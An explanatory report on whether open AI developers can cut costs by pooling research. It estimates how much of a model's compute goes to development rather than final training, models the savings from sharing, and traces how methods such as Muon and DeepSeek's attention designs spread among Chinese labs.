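# Pooling research and development costs among open AI developers

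## What does it mean for open AI developers to pool research costs?

Open AI developers are organisations that publish their models for others to download, run on their own machines and change. When they pool research costs, they share the work of finding out how to build a good model, so none of them has to pay for all of it. They may publish what they learn, maintain shared software and datasets, or jointly fund a single model. Interest in the idea has grown as costs have risen. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the Databricks co-founder Konwinski (2026) put the full cost of training a new version of a leading model in the billions of dollars, which few organisations can raise alone.

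### How a lab makes a large model

A large language model produces text by doing arithmetic on a very long list of numbers, called its parameters or "weights". A computer sets these numbers by starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents.

Much of the work comes before the full-size model is trained. Researchers train small models to compare designs and settings, and try to predict which differences will hold at full size. Many ideas fail, some only after an expensive larger test. Other staff gather text and code for the training data, remove duplicates and junk, decide how much of each kind to use, and often have an existing model write extra material.

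Once the lab has settled on a recipe, it commits to the final training run, which produces the model it will release. According to *Position*, a paper on public support for open AI (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), this takes thousands of specialised chips (GPUs) working for weeks or months, and engineers who know how to keep a supercomputer busy. Pretraining, the long phase of learning to predict text, produces a model that can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the lab trains it further on examples of good answers, people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and tasks that a computer can mark, such as programming exercises.

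Development compute is the computing that a lab spends on experiments, failed runs, data generation and tests before and around the final training run. It appears to make up most of the total, about 80 per cent on the estimates cited in *How open model ecosystems compound* (Lambert, 2026). Pooling can reduce this spending because development mostly yields knowledge, which other labs can use. If one lab learns that a certain mix of data works badly at scale, a second lab that hears of it can skip the test. The second lab still has to pay for its own training run unless it builds on the first lab's weights.

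### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

How much a second lab can learn depends on what the first one releases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep most of their models closed. Customers send requests to the company's servers through an interface called an API and get responses back (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*), but they never receive the model itself.

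Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, run the model on private servers and fine-tune it (train it a little further for a particular job). *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, points out that "open source" in AI mostly means only open weights. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and development records.

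Fully open models are rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI and finds that none includes the account of training data that the definition requires. Mozilla does point to one national model, trained by a Swiss public consortium on public supercomputers, that was released with its weights, data and training code.

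Open-weight and fully open releases save money for different people. Weights alone greatly help a company that wants a capable model without training one. They help a rival developer less, because it still has to guess at the experiments behind the model. However, a lab can contribute a good deal of research without being fully open, since some developers keep their data private but publish long technical reports on their methods.

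### Public goods, spillovers and free-riding

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude people who haven't paid. A training method meets both conditions once a lab has published it. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released models with improvements to the "mixture of experts", a design that needs less computing because it uses only part of the network for each piece of text. Labs around the world then took up the same line of work, according to People's Daily. DeepSeek could still use the method itself, and it could not withdraw the method from the other labs.

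Unlike published papers, a chip being used for one lab's experiment isn't available for another's, and its owner decides who can use it. The New York start-up Reflection AI can read DeepSeek's papers for free, but Forlini reports that it signed a $6.3 billion deal with SpaceX for access to Nvidia chips, and another worth $1 billion with the cloud provider Nebius. Governments can also restrict access to chips. American export rules keep certain Nvidia chips from Chinese labs, but no such rule can recall a paper once it is published. Konwinski complains that universities, whose research made modern AI possible, now have almost no access to the best systems that came out of it.

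Downloadable weights fall between a method and a chip, because copying the file costs almost nothing but running it for many users takes a steady supply of computing power. Tan and colleagues therefore class large open models as "impure" public goods. They compare these models to a free library so big that readers must hire a guide to find a book. Licences can add further limits. Meta's terms for its Llama models, for example, restrict some uses and allow the company to withdraw permission.

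A hypothetical example shows why public goods are hard to fund. Four labs are each about to train a similar model, and experiments costing $10 million would reveal a method that saves each lab $4 million. No lab would fund the experiments alone, since it would spend $10 million to save $4 million. If the four split the cost equally, each pays $2.5 million and comes out $1.5 million ahead.

Now suppose one lab says it has no budget for joint work. The other three can still go ahead at about $3.3 million each, for a small gain. When they publish, the lab that stayed out saves $4 million. That saving is a spillover, the benefit one developer gets from another's research without paying for it. Free-riding means benefiting from shared work while contributing less than one would if the work depended on it. The lab is also free-riding, then, if it would have paid its share to keep the project from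 failing. A university group that never had any money to give would receive a spillover without free-riding, and the labs that paid would be no worse off for it.

If a second lab dropped out, the remaining two would each have to spend $5 million to save $4 million. They would stop, so nobody would run experiments that were worth $16 million to the four labs together.

### Three ways of pooling

Real developers pool more loosely than the four labs do, often without a contract. In informal pooling, each lab publishes its methods, and usually its weights, and reuses what others have published. Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects* about open models, thinks the leading Chinese labs come closest to this system, because their thorough technical reports reduce what other labs have to spend on testing the same ideas. A lab that takes part gives up some of its lead to everyone, including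 closed companies, although Lambert expects those companies to gain less because they tend to be some months ahead already. In return, the lab gets whatever the others choose to publish and cannot demand more.

Developers can also share tools and data. Tan and colleagues list many examples, including PyTorch, a software library for building and training neural networks, and a suite of model tests from the non-profit EleutherAI that has become a de facto industry standard. The non-profit LAION assembled collections of captioned images that made the image generator Stable Diffusion possible. Contributors give engineers' time, code and cleaned data. In return, they get tools and data they would otherwise have to build and repair themselves, and a common way to compare results.

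Ordinary open-source software has a great advantage in upkeep because its users find faults and send back fixes, which spreads the cost across all of them. Lambert argues that a released model has no comparable loop, and that nearly all of the cost stays with its developer. Even the shared tools suffer, because AI companies tend to take a public version, improve it in-house and keep the improvements. Lambert's example is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for large mixture-of-experts models, where no truly open recipe existed in May 2026. Tan and colleagues note that unclear copyright also makes datasets risky to share. Records of how people use and rate a model are valuable for post-training, but they generally stay inside the company that collected them.

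The most demanding arrangement is joint funding of one model, usually through a consortium, a group of organisations that fund or carry out research together under agreed rules. Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition and the European project OpenEuroLLM are attempts to build models jointly. Lambert argues for a consortium of companies in Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, on the grounds that many firms that cannot afford a leading model would pay a tenth of its cost, or a fiftieth if enough partners joined. For a $2 billion model, each firm would pay $200 million or $40 million.

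If a consortium is going to publish its model anyway, access to the model gives partners little reason to help fund it. Lambert suggests offering them some say over development, such as which sizes of model to train, or early access, so that they can use the model and build their own tools around it before everyone else. Lambert admits to an instinct that the idea will fail. Training a good model takes a single team with a clear aim and close control over hardware, data and software, and a committee of funders with different needs could easily get in the way. But Lambert bets that rising costs will eventually leave companies that depend on open models with no better option.

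### Who the open developers are, and who pays them

The developers who might enter such arrangements at the end of 2026 live on very different kinds of income.

Chinese labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax charge for metered use of their models and raise the rest of their money from investors, who in DeepSeek's case include Tencent, the battery maker CATL and China Mobile, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). Nvidia pays for its Nemotron models out of its chip business. The analyst Chen Jing, interviewed by Tao (2026) in *Nvidia's $6b open-weight push highlights China's AI pressure*, sees this as commercially logical because chips complement models and sell better when models are cheap or free.

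Non-profits such as EleutherAI and LAION depend on grants and other outside support. LAION, for example, has used publicly funded supercomputers in Germany and Italy. Taxpayers fund public projects such as OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 European institutions that has more than 10 million GPU-hours on four European machines, according to Tan and colleagues. Start-ups such as Reflection AI spend investors' money while they build sales to businesses and governments. Large technology companies, including Alibaba, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also release open models and cover the cost from the rest of their business.

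Several of these funding sources look fragile. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026) reports that Z.ai took in 954 million yuan in the first half of 2026, including 825 million from its open platform and API, and spent 2.1 billion yuan on research and development. MiniMax almost quadrupled its revenue in the same period, but its adjusted loss more than doubled, to about $293 million, according to Caijing's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026). Nvidia is far richer, but in Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*, Lambert cites a reported figure of $26 billion for its open-model effort and is unsure whether the models will create enough demand for chips to pay that back.

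A lab that is short of money gains more from sharing research, but it also has more reason to let others pay for it. Even when joint work would cost every developer less, funding it may not be in any one firm's interest. This leaves open who would pay for it and what would keep them paying.

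## How much of a model's cost could be shared?

Development compute is the part of a model's cost that labs could most easily share. The saving depends on how much of the budget goes to development and how much of that work other labs duplicate. Researchers have decent evidence on the size of development budgets, but they can still only guess at the amount of duplication.

### What companies spend before the final run

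Companies rarely publish how they divide their computing between experiments and final training runs. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their total spending on research computing when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) compare those totals with the models the two companies had released, and estimate that final training runs took 22.6 per cent of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. Their estimate for OpenAI in 2024 is 9.6 per cent. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing that year, while MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million over twelve months.

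Denain and Wu had to work out the cost of the final runs themselves. For most models, they started from Epoch AI's database, which measures training compute in arithmetic operations. They divided the number of operations by the number a chip performs in an hour to get chip-hours, then multiplied by an hourly rental price to get dollars.

Nvidia's H800 chip can in theory perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, but training never reaches that speed. At 25 per cent of it, a hypothetical training run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations would take about 3.4 million chip-hours and cost about $6.7 million at $2 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu didn't know the true speed or price, so they assumed 15 to 35 per cent of the theoretical speed for most training and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Across those ranges, the same run could cost from $3.6 million to $17 million. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with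 different values to see how much the results varied. They also matched each period's spending with models released one quarter later, since a lab pays for development months before a release.

Denain and Wu warn that all three shares have wide margins of error. MiniMax's share is uncertain because its video generator, Hailuo 02, may account for about 40 per cent of the company's final training compute, and Denain and Wu could only place the generator's cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 6.4 to 23.5. This estimate is probably too low, because the research total still includes the experiments for Hailuo. Z.ai's disclosed total leaves out hardware that the company owns, so its true share may be below 12.3 per cent.

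The OpenAI estimate has weaker foundations. Epoch AI based it on press reports about documents that investors saw in September 2024, which relied on projections for the rest of the year. The reports gave $3 billion for training, plus $1 billion for research that OpenAI was writing off over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion. For the model GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour, which gives a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion. At the top of that range, GPT-4.5 alone would account for almost a quarter of the $5 billion total. Final runs would still be a minority of the spending, but the 9.6 per cent figure is a very rough estimate.

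### Records from inside the labs

Computing logs avoid most of this guesswork. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted the GPU-hours behind Olmo 3, a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The family has a small and a larger model, each with a version that follows instructions and a version that reasons at length before answering. Development took 82.2 per cent of the 8.34 million GPU-hours.

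| Stage of Olmo 3 | Total GPU-hours (millions) | Development GPU-hours (millions) | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.07 | 2.79 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training (a shorter phase on selected data) and data mixing | 2.48 | 2.42 | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 92.9% |
| Training on preferences between answers | 0.07 | 0.07 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 | 1.30 | 91.8% |
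| Total | 8.34 | 6.85 | 82.2% |

These figures leave out another 4.9 million hours that the institute spent generating training data on a different kind of chip, because hours on the two chips aren't comparable.

Pretraining has the lowest development share in the table but the most development hours, because the runs are so large. Together with mid-training and data mixing, it accounts for three-quarters of all development computing, so labs that want to pool costs would do best to start there. Development took only about half of the compute for earlier Olmo models. Morrison and colleagues attribute the larger share for Olmo 3 to its number of stages. A project that only does pretraining has one main round of experiments, while Olmo 3 had at least six.

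Moshi, a model that holds spoken conversations, needed even more development for each hour of final training. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs from Moshi's developer, the French lab Kyutai. The project used about 3 million GPU-hours, of which final training took less than 4 per cent. Design and tuning took 71 per cent, and debugging and failed runs almost 14 per cent. Another 11 per cent went on safety analyses and ablations, in which researchers remove or change one part of a model to see how much it matters.

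In the detailed logs, 13 per cent of the runs used 89 per cent of the compute. That would make pooling easier to organise, because labs could compare plans for a few hundred expensive experiments and ignore thousands of cheap ones.

Final training took a larger share in an older project, BLOOM, a language model that more than a thousand researchers built together on a French public supercomputer in 2021 and 2022. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) reports that the project used 3.46 million GPU-hours, of which the final run took 1.08 million, or 31 per cent. Some of the rest wasn't overhead, because it went on smaller models that the project also released.

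### Why the shares differ

López-Rauhut and colleagues think novelty explains much of the gap between Moshi and other models. Kyutai built a fairly standard text model as a starting point for Moshi, and the final run took 15.5 per cent of the compute spent on that model. For pretraining the speech model itself, which had much less earlier work to build on, the final run took 3.9 per cent. Kyutai couldn't rely on small test models as much as developers of text models do, so it had to run more of its experiments at scale.

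Final runs' share of the total also depends on what each developer counts. Kyutai was a new lab and built Moshi from scratch, so its logs include early exploration that an established lab would have done for previous models and wouldn't count again. The BLOOM figure covers only the work on one supercomputer. A company's accounts include basic research and models it never releases, which lowers the share of final runs.

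The share can also change quickly at a single company. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI's spending on research computing would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, although GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Budgets have since grown a great deal. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

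Some of the differences come from the unit of measurement. BLOOM's final run took 31 per cent of the GPU-hours but 37 per cent of the electricity, because it ran on newer chips that draw more power than the older ones used for most of the experiments. Counting operations can change the final run's share even more, because a final run keeps its chips fairly busy, while experiments lose time to crashes, debugging and waits between jobs. Suppose a lab spends $20 million on a final run and $80 million on experiments, and its chips are twice as busy during the final run. That run accounts for 20 per cent of the money but a third of the operations.

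Counting operations should make the gap between development and final training smaller, not larger as Morrison and colleagues write, because an idle chip performs no operations. Money is the better measure for a question about costs, since a lab pays for its chips even when they are idle.

### How much pooling could save

Suppose that N labs are each about to build a similar model. Each would spend F on its final run and E on development. A share d of the development work is the same at every lab, and the labs could do it once for everyone. A lab working alone pays F + E. If the labs pool the common work and split the cost equally, each pays dE/N for it instead of dE. Each lab's cost is then

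F + (1 − d)E + dE/N

and its saving is dE − dE/N, which is the same as dE(1 − 1/N).

If five labs each have F = 20 and E = 80, which is close to the split for Olmo 3, each pays 100 when working alone. If they share development and d is 0.5, each lab pays 20 for its final run, 40 for its own development and 8 for a fifth of the shared development, or 68 in total. If d is 1, each pays 20 for its final run and 16 for a fifth of all development, or 36 in total. The table gives the cost per lab for other cases.

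| Number of labs | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 | 80 | 60 |
| 5 | 93.6 | 68 | 36 |
| 20 | 92.4 | 62 | 24 |

Most of the saving comes from the first few partners. With d at 0.5, two labs get the cost down to 80, and adding more partners could not bring it below 60.

The saving depends much more on d than on the exact split between development and final training. Development took between 77 and 90 per cent of the money at the three companies that Denain and Wu examined. Across that range, five labs with d at 0.5 would save between 31 and 36 per cent. If development's share, E, stays at 80 per cent and d rises from 0.1 to 1, the saving rises from 6 to 64 per cent.

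Nobody appears to have measured d, so the 0.5 in the example is only an illustration. Measuring it would require someone to go through rival labs' experiment logs and decide which runs addressed the same question. The records from Kyutai and the Allen Institute show that labs can account for their computing in detail, but one lab was building a speech model and the other a text model, so there is little reason to expect the same overlap as between two direct rivals.

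The formula also leaves out the cost of sharing, since staff have to write up results, clean up code and answer questions. If that work cost each of the five labs 5, the saving at d = 0.5 would shrink from 32 to 27, and at d = 0.1 it would almost disappear. A lab that could never have afforded the experiments doesn't save any money, though it may get a better model. The formula doesn't show whether open labs actually save money this way. Partners who fund one joint model would also split F.

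Research computing is only part of a developer's budget, so a saving on it reduces total expenses by a smaller percentage. According to Epoch AI, research computing made up about 42 per cent of Anthropic's expenses in 2025, 45 per cent of MiniMax's in the first three quarters of that year and 59 per cent of Z.ai's in the first half. Most of the rest went on staff and on the computing needed to serve customers. If MiniMax cut its spending on research computing by 32 per cent, its total expenses would fall by about 14 per cent, or more if it also saved staff time. Pooling research does little to reduce the cost of serving users, which is large for a company with many users. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

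### What resists sharing

Labs tune their software to their own machines, so settings that work well on one cluster may leave chips idle on another. Denain and Wu assume that most of the Chinese models used Nvidia's H800, which matches the H100 in peak speed but has worse memory and slower links between chips.

Reinforcement learning for Olmo 3, for example, used some chips to generate long trial answers and others to update the model with those answers. The updating chips stood idle about 75 per cent of the time, even after a lot of engineering work. Another lab could reuse the code, but it would have to find the right balance between the two groups of chips on its own cluster.

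Data causes a similar problem, because the best mixture depends on which documents a lab has. A lab with other sources or languages can borrow the method, and perhaps the rough proportions, but it still has to test them. Unless labs share the data too, they could be unable to share a good part of the 2.4 million hours that the Allen Institute spent on mid-training and data mixing.

Every lab also makes its own mistakes. At Kyutai, 42 per cent of the runs failed because of bugs, wrong configurations or poor settings. The team cancelled most of these runs quickly, so they used only 10 per cent of the compute. Debugging used another 3.9 per cent. Regular checks on models during training took about 10 per cent, and any lab training its own model has to repeat them. Together these come to at most a little under a quarter of Moshi's compute, because checks made during failed runs are counted twice.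 If none of this work could be shared, d for a project like Moshi could hardly exceed 0.75. Warnings from other labs might prevent some of the failures, but differences in hardware and data would probably lower d further.

Staff also have knowledge that they haven't written down. A technical report gives the settings that worked, but it may not explain how an engineer could tell that a run was going wrong. Some developers try to share this knowledge. For example, López-Rauhut and colleagues mention that Meta published a logbook of informal notes with its model OPT.

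Kyutai's experience suggests that such knowledge can save a lot of compute. After training Moshi, the team adapted it into a tool that generates artificial speech data. Moshi's post-training had taken about 110 times as much compute in total as its final run, while the speech tool took about nine times as much as its own final run. The two jobs weren't identical, but the team already knew most of what worked. A different lab that had only the paper would probably save less.

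### When duplication is worth paying for

Several attempts at the same problem can be better than one if nobody knows which approach will work. Suppose five labs want to fix the same fault in training, and any one approach has a 30 per cent chance of success. If they pool their money behind a single attempt, their chance stays at 30 per cent, but if each lab tries a different approach and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent.

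But more attempts aren't always better. If each costs $10 million and a solution is worth $100 million to the group, a fourth attempt just pays for itself, because it raises the chance of success by 10.3 percentage points, which is worth $10.3 million. A fifth loses money because it adds only 7.2 points, worth $7.2 million.

The economist Richard Nelson worked on this problem at RAND, a research institute that studied research policy for the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he concluded that parallel projects made most sense when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, was very unsure which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the full system. In a 1961 article, he warned that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

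*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) goes through the main example from that article. A prototype fighter plane costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40 per cent chance of turning out well, in which case the Air Force can finish the plane for $50 million in another 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it takes $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million, and the expected time is 58 months. With two prototypes built at the same time, the chance that both turn out badly is only 36 per cent. Even with the second prototype's $10 million included, the expected cost falls to $88 million, and the expected time falls to about 51 months. A third prototype would save about four more months but raise the expected cost to about $91 million.

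Scherer objects that Nelson overlooked the cheaper option of building prototypes one at a time and stopping at the first good one. With a limit of three prototypes, the expected cost is $80.4 million, but the plane takes almost 66 months. If the five labs likewise tried their approaches in turn, they would need 2.8 attempts on average instead of five and would still have an 83 per cent chance of success. In the worst case, though, they would wait five times as long. Parallel attempts mainly save time, and Scherer finds that they are worth more when the result is more valuable, because each month of delay then costs more.

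The attempts also have to differ. Scherer warns that an organisation running several projects may favour the same broad approach in all of them. If all five labs tried the same idea, they would pay for it five times and still have only a 30 per cent chance of success. Pooling could make this duplication more likely, since labs that read the same reports and use the same tools may end up with the same ideas.

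Labs in a pool could deal with this by agreeing to try different approaches and promptly telling each other what failed. They would then save the cost of repeated tests while keeping the variety. Only the repeated tests belong in d, because counting different approaches to the same problem as duplication would overstate what pooling can save.

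## Do open labs already save money by learning from each other?

Open labs reuse each other's research, often within months, and a few of their papers show roughly how much computing a borrowed method saves. Nobody has added up the savings for a whole lab. The best evidence comes from China, where several leading labs publish their model weights and long reports on how they trained the models.

Lambert argued in May 2026 that because these reports spare other labs some testing, Chinese labs could keep building models for longer than outsiders expect. But the saving also depends on shared tools, and Lambert thinks labs will probably have to give up their private versions of public software for the system to work. Lambert bases the argument on how the labs behave, not on their accounts. The labs' technical reports allow a closer check, because they cite earlier work and describe what the labs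 had to change when building on it.

### Muon, a cheaper way to train

An optimizer is the part of the training software that calculates how to change a model's weights after each batch of text. The standard one, AdamW, calculates the change for each weight separately. Muon treats the weights in a layer as a matrix, or grid of numbers, and works on the change to the whole matrix. That change is usually strong in a few directions and weak in the rest, so the model learns mostly along those few. Muon evens out the strengths by replacing the change M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strength of each direction, with UVᵀ, which sets every strength to 1. The exact calculation is slow, so Muon approximates it by applying a short formula repeatedly, usually five times.

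Keller Jordan and six co-authors published the Muon optimizer in 2024 and made its code free. Jordan's code page, *Muon optimizer*, reports that models learned over 30 per cent more efficiently from the same text, while training took less than 3 per cent longer. Early tests used small models, and nobody knew whether the gain would hold for large ones.

In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) at Moonshot report that Muon's advantage at first faded with bigger models and more text, because some weights kept growing. They added weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, and rescaled the changes so that matrices of different shapes learned at similar rates. The rescaling also made Muon's changes about the same size as AdamW's, so a lab could switch from AdamW without searching for new settings.

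With these fixes, Muon needed only about 52 per cent of the operations AdamW needed to reach the same quality. Liu and colleagues measured this on five model sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. They then trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, and compared it with an otherwise identical model trained with AdamW. After 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word), Moonlight scored 37.2 on a programming test and the AdamW model scored 29.3. The two were almost level on general knowledge, and Moonlight did slightly worse on one reasoning test. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) has since reported that Muon matched or beat AdamW on two designs from Nvidia's Nemotron family, the larger with 72 billion parameters.

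Moonshot published its study in February 2025 and released the code. By August, Z.ai was using Muon with the same rescaling, according to its report *GLM-4.5* (2025). DeepSeek released its first Muon-trained flagship on 23 April 2026, a date given in Nvidia's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek followed Moonshot's weight decay and rescaling, which let it reuse its AdamW settings.

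By a rough estimate, this spillover saved Z.ai about $9 million on the training run for GLM-4.5. The model uses 32 billion parameters for each token and trained on 23 trillion tokens, which takes about 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations at the usual six per parameter per token. At a quarter of an H800 chip's peak speed and $2 an hour, those operations would cost about $10 million with Muon. If AdamW had needed 1/0.52 times as many, the run would have cost about $19 million. This assumes that the 0.52 ratio, measured on much smaller models, holds for GLM-4.5, which has no AdamW-trained version for comparison. The saving is small beside the $216 million that Z.ai spent on research computing in a year, but Muon should also have made many of the experiments cheaper, so the full saving could be a good deal larger.

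By the same arithmetic, Moonlight cost about $200,000 to train, not counting failed attempts and salaries. Z.ai could easily have afforded to repeat that run. The paper probably helped Z.ai more by showing which idea to test than by saving it the cost of the run, since there were many to choose from: Liu and colleagues cite nine other papers that proposed improvements on AdamW. An estimate that counts only the experiments a lab avoids repeating would miss this benefit.

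The method still needed work at every lab that took it up. When Moonshot tried plain Muon on a model with 53 billion parameters, some of its internal scores passed 1,000, a level that can make training collapse. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot invented a way to cap these scores at 100 and then trained a trillion-parameter model without any sudden jumps in its error. DeepSeek left out the cap because its new design could control the scores in another way.

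### DeepSeek's attention and experts

When a language model writes a new token, it uses a mechanism called attention to draw on the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, it stores a set of numbers for each earlier token, and with a long document these fill up the chip's memory. DeepSeek's "latent attention" compresses these numbers. In the version Z.ai later tested, each layer stores 576 numbers per token, 72 per cent fewer than the 2,048 in a common alternative.

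DeepSeek also changed the mixture-of-experts design by dividing the network into many small experts, plus a shared one that handles every token. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 256 small experts and uses eight of them at a time. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) reports that in small-model experiments, experts and Muon each reduced the model's errors, and the gains mostly added up. Labs can therefore benefit from combining ideas from different rivals.

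Moonshot saved money by learning from DeepSeek within about two months of DeepSeek-V3's release. Liu and colleagues built Moonlight on a small version of DeepSeek-V3, partly so they could compare it with DeepSeek's published results. Moonshot also saved work on serving the model, because popular serving programs that supported DeepSeek-V3 could already run Moonlight, according to Moonshot's notes on the hosting company FriendliAI's page *Moonlight 16B A3B*.

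Kimi K2, which followed in July 2025, has the same width and number of layers (61) as DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot concentrated its experiments on the parts it thought it could improve. It raised the number of experts from 256 to 384 while still using eight at a time, because its tests on small models suggested that this would reach the same quality with about 13 per cent fewer operations. It also halved the number of attention heads, the parallel units that draw on earlier text. Keeping all 128 would have reduced the model's error by only about 1 per cent, but would have raised the computing needed to run the model on long documents by 83 per cent.

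Z.ai did not use latent attention in GLM-4.5. When it tried the design for its next model, it found that latent attention and Muon worked badly together. On a programming test, a trial model with latent attention scored 33.5, against 38.5 with the older kind of attention. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that Z.ai recovered most of the loss by applying Muon to each attention head separately. Z.ai also reduced the number of heads by a third, because DeepSeek had chosen its number to suit the H800 and Z.ai wanted to run the model on other chips. DeepSeek now applies Muon head by head as well. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) cites GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 as further evidence that this works, but doesn't say whether DeepSeek got the idea from either.

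GLM-5 also uses the sparse attention method that DeepSeek introduced in 2025. A small add-on network picks out the earlier tokens that matter, and the model skips the rest. This cuts the computing for attention on long documents by a third to a half. A lab can add the method to an already trained model, so Z.ai didn't have to start again. DeepSeek used 943.7 billion tokens to adapt its own model, while Z.ai found that 20 billion were enough after a short warm-up. DeepSeek might also have managed with fewer, so going second may not explain the whole difference.

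Before settling on sparse attention, Z.ai compared other ways to reduce the computing that attention needs. It trained four variants of an older 9-billion-parameter model on 190 billion tokens each, and all four lost accuracy on long documents. Z.ai then added sparse attention to a different small model, which lost almost no accuracy. At six operations per parameter per token, training the four variants took about 0.6 per cent as much computing as training GLM-5, or somewhat more because long documents need extra work. Testing a borrowed idea can thus take little computing compared with the final run, though the figure leaves out any tests that Z.ai didn't report.

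The table shows how the methods spread.

| Model | Developer | Date | Muon | Latent attention | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| Moonlight | Moonshot | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | August 2025 | Yes | No | No |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
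| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | April 2026 | Yes | Replaced | Yes |

Labs also replace some of what they borrow with their own designs. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, uses a form of latent attention in only 24 of its 93 layers, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). The other 69 use Moonshot's own design.

### Shared training and serving software

Code can save a lab more engineering time than a paper does. Muon has to process each matrix whole, but large training runs split each matrix across many chips. Liu and colleagues solved this with code based on Megatron-LM, Nvidia's free training software, and planned to contribute it to that project. Nvidia now supports Muon in Megatron. In its tests on Kimi K2's design, chips did about 2 per cent less work per second on the model itself with Muon than with AdamW, a small loss if Muon nearly halves the computation needed for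 training. PyTorch has a built-in version of Muon with a setting for Moonshot's rescaling, so any lab that trains with PyTorch can use the rescaling without writing its own code for it.

DeepSeek uses shared software and contributes to it. It wrote most of the low-level code for DeepSeek-V4 in TileLang, a free programming language for AI chips, and works with the language's maintainers. It also released MegaMoE, a program that makes mixture-of-experts models run 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast in ordinary use by letting chips exchange data while they calculate. DeepSeek tested the method on Nvidia and Huawei chips, but the code it announced was for Nvidia's.

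Many labs and hosting companies depend on the free programs vLLM and SGLang to serve models to users. A lab that copies a design these programs already support can release a model with little extra work, as Moonshot did with Moonlight. This also gives labs a reason to stay close to well-known designs, even when another might be slightly better.

Because there is no open recipe for large-scale reinforcement learning, labs must do much of the work themselves. Z.ai, for example, had to build much new infrastructure on top of a framework called slime to train GLM-5. Two start-ups, Thinking Machines and Prime Intellect, sell partly closed tools that support open models. Lambert is unsure whether such tools are open enough to keep costs down for everyone.

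### Why the gap with closed labs may not shrink

Saving money doesn't necessarily help open labs catch up. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026). A method that doubles what each lab gets from its chips leaves a tenfold gap unchanged. The gap narrows only if the method helps poorer labs more than richer ones, and Epoch AI doubts that copying research helps them much more.

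Ideas do spread between labs. Epoch AI points out that a small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months, with little public information. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But closed labs can read open papers just as easily, and researchers move both ways between open and closed labs. A lab that copies a new model also has to train its own, which might take three months, while its rivals keep working. Epoch AI also doubts that poorer labs can simply invent better methods, since testing ideas takes a lot of computing power and richer labs can pay researchers more.

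Epoch AI also cites as evidence how much MiniMax and Z.ai still spend on experiments. This spending shows that reading other labs' reports hasn't removed the need for experiments, but not how much the two companies would have spent without those reports. A lab that saves $10 million on one set of tests may well spend it on another, in which case its accounts would show no saving even though it had learned more for the same money.

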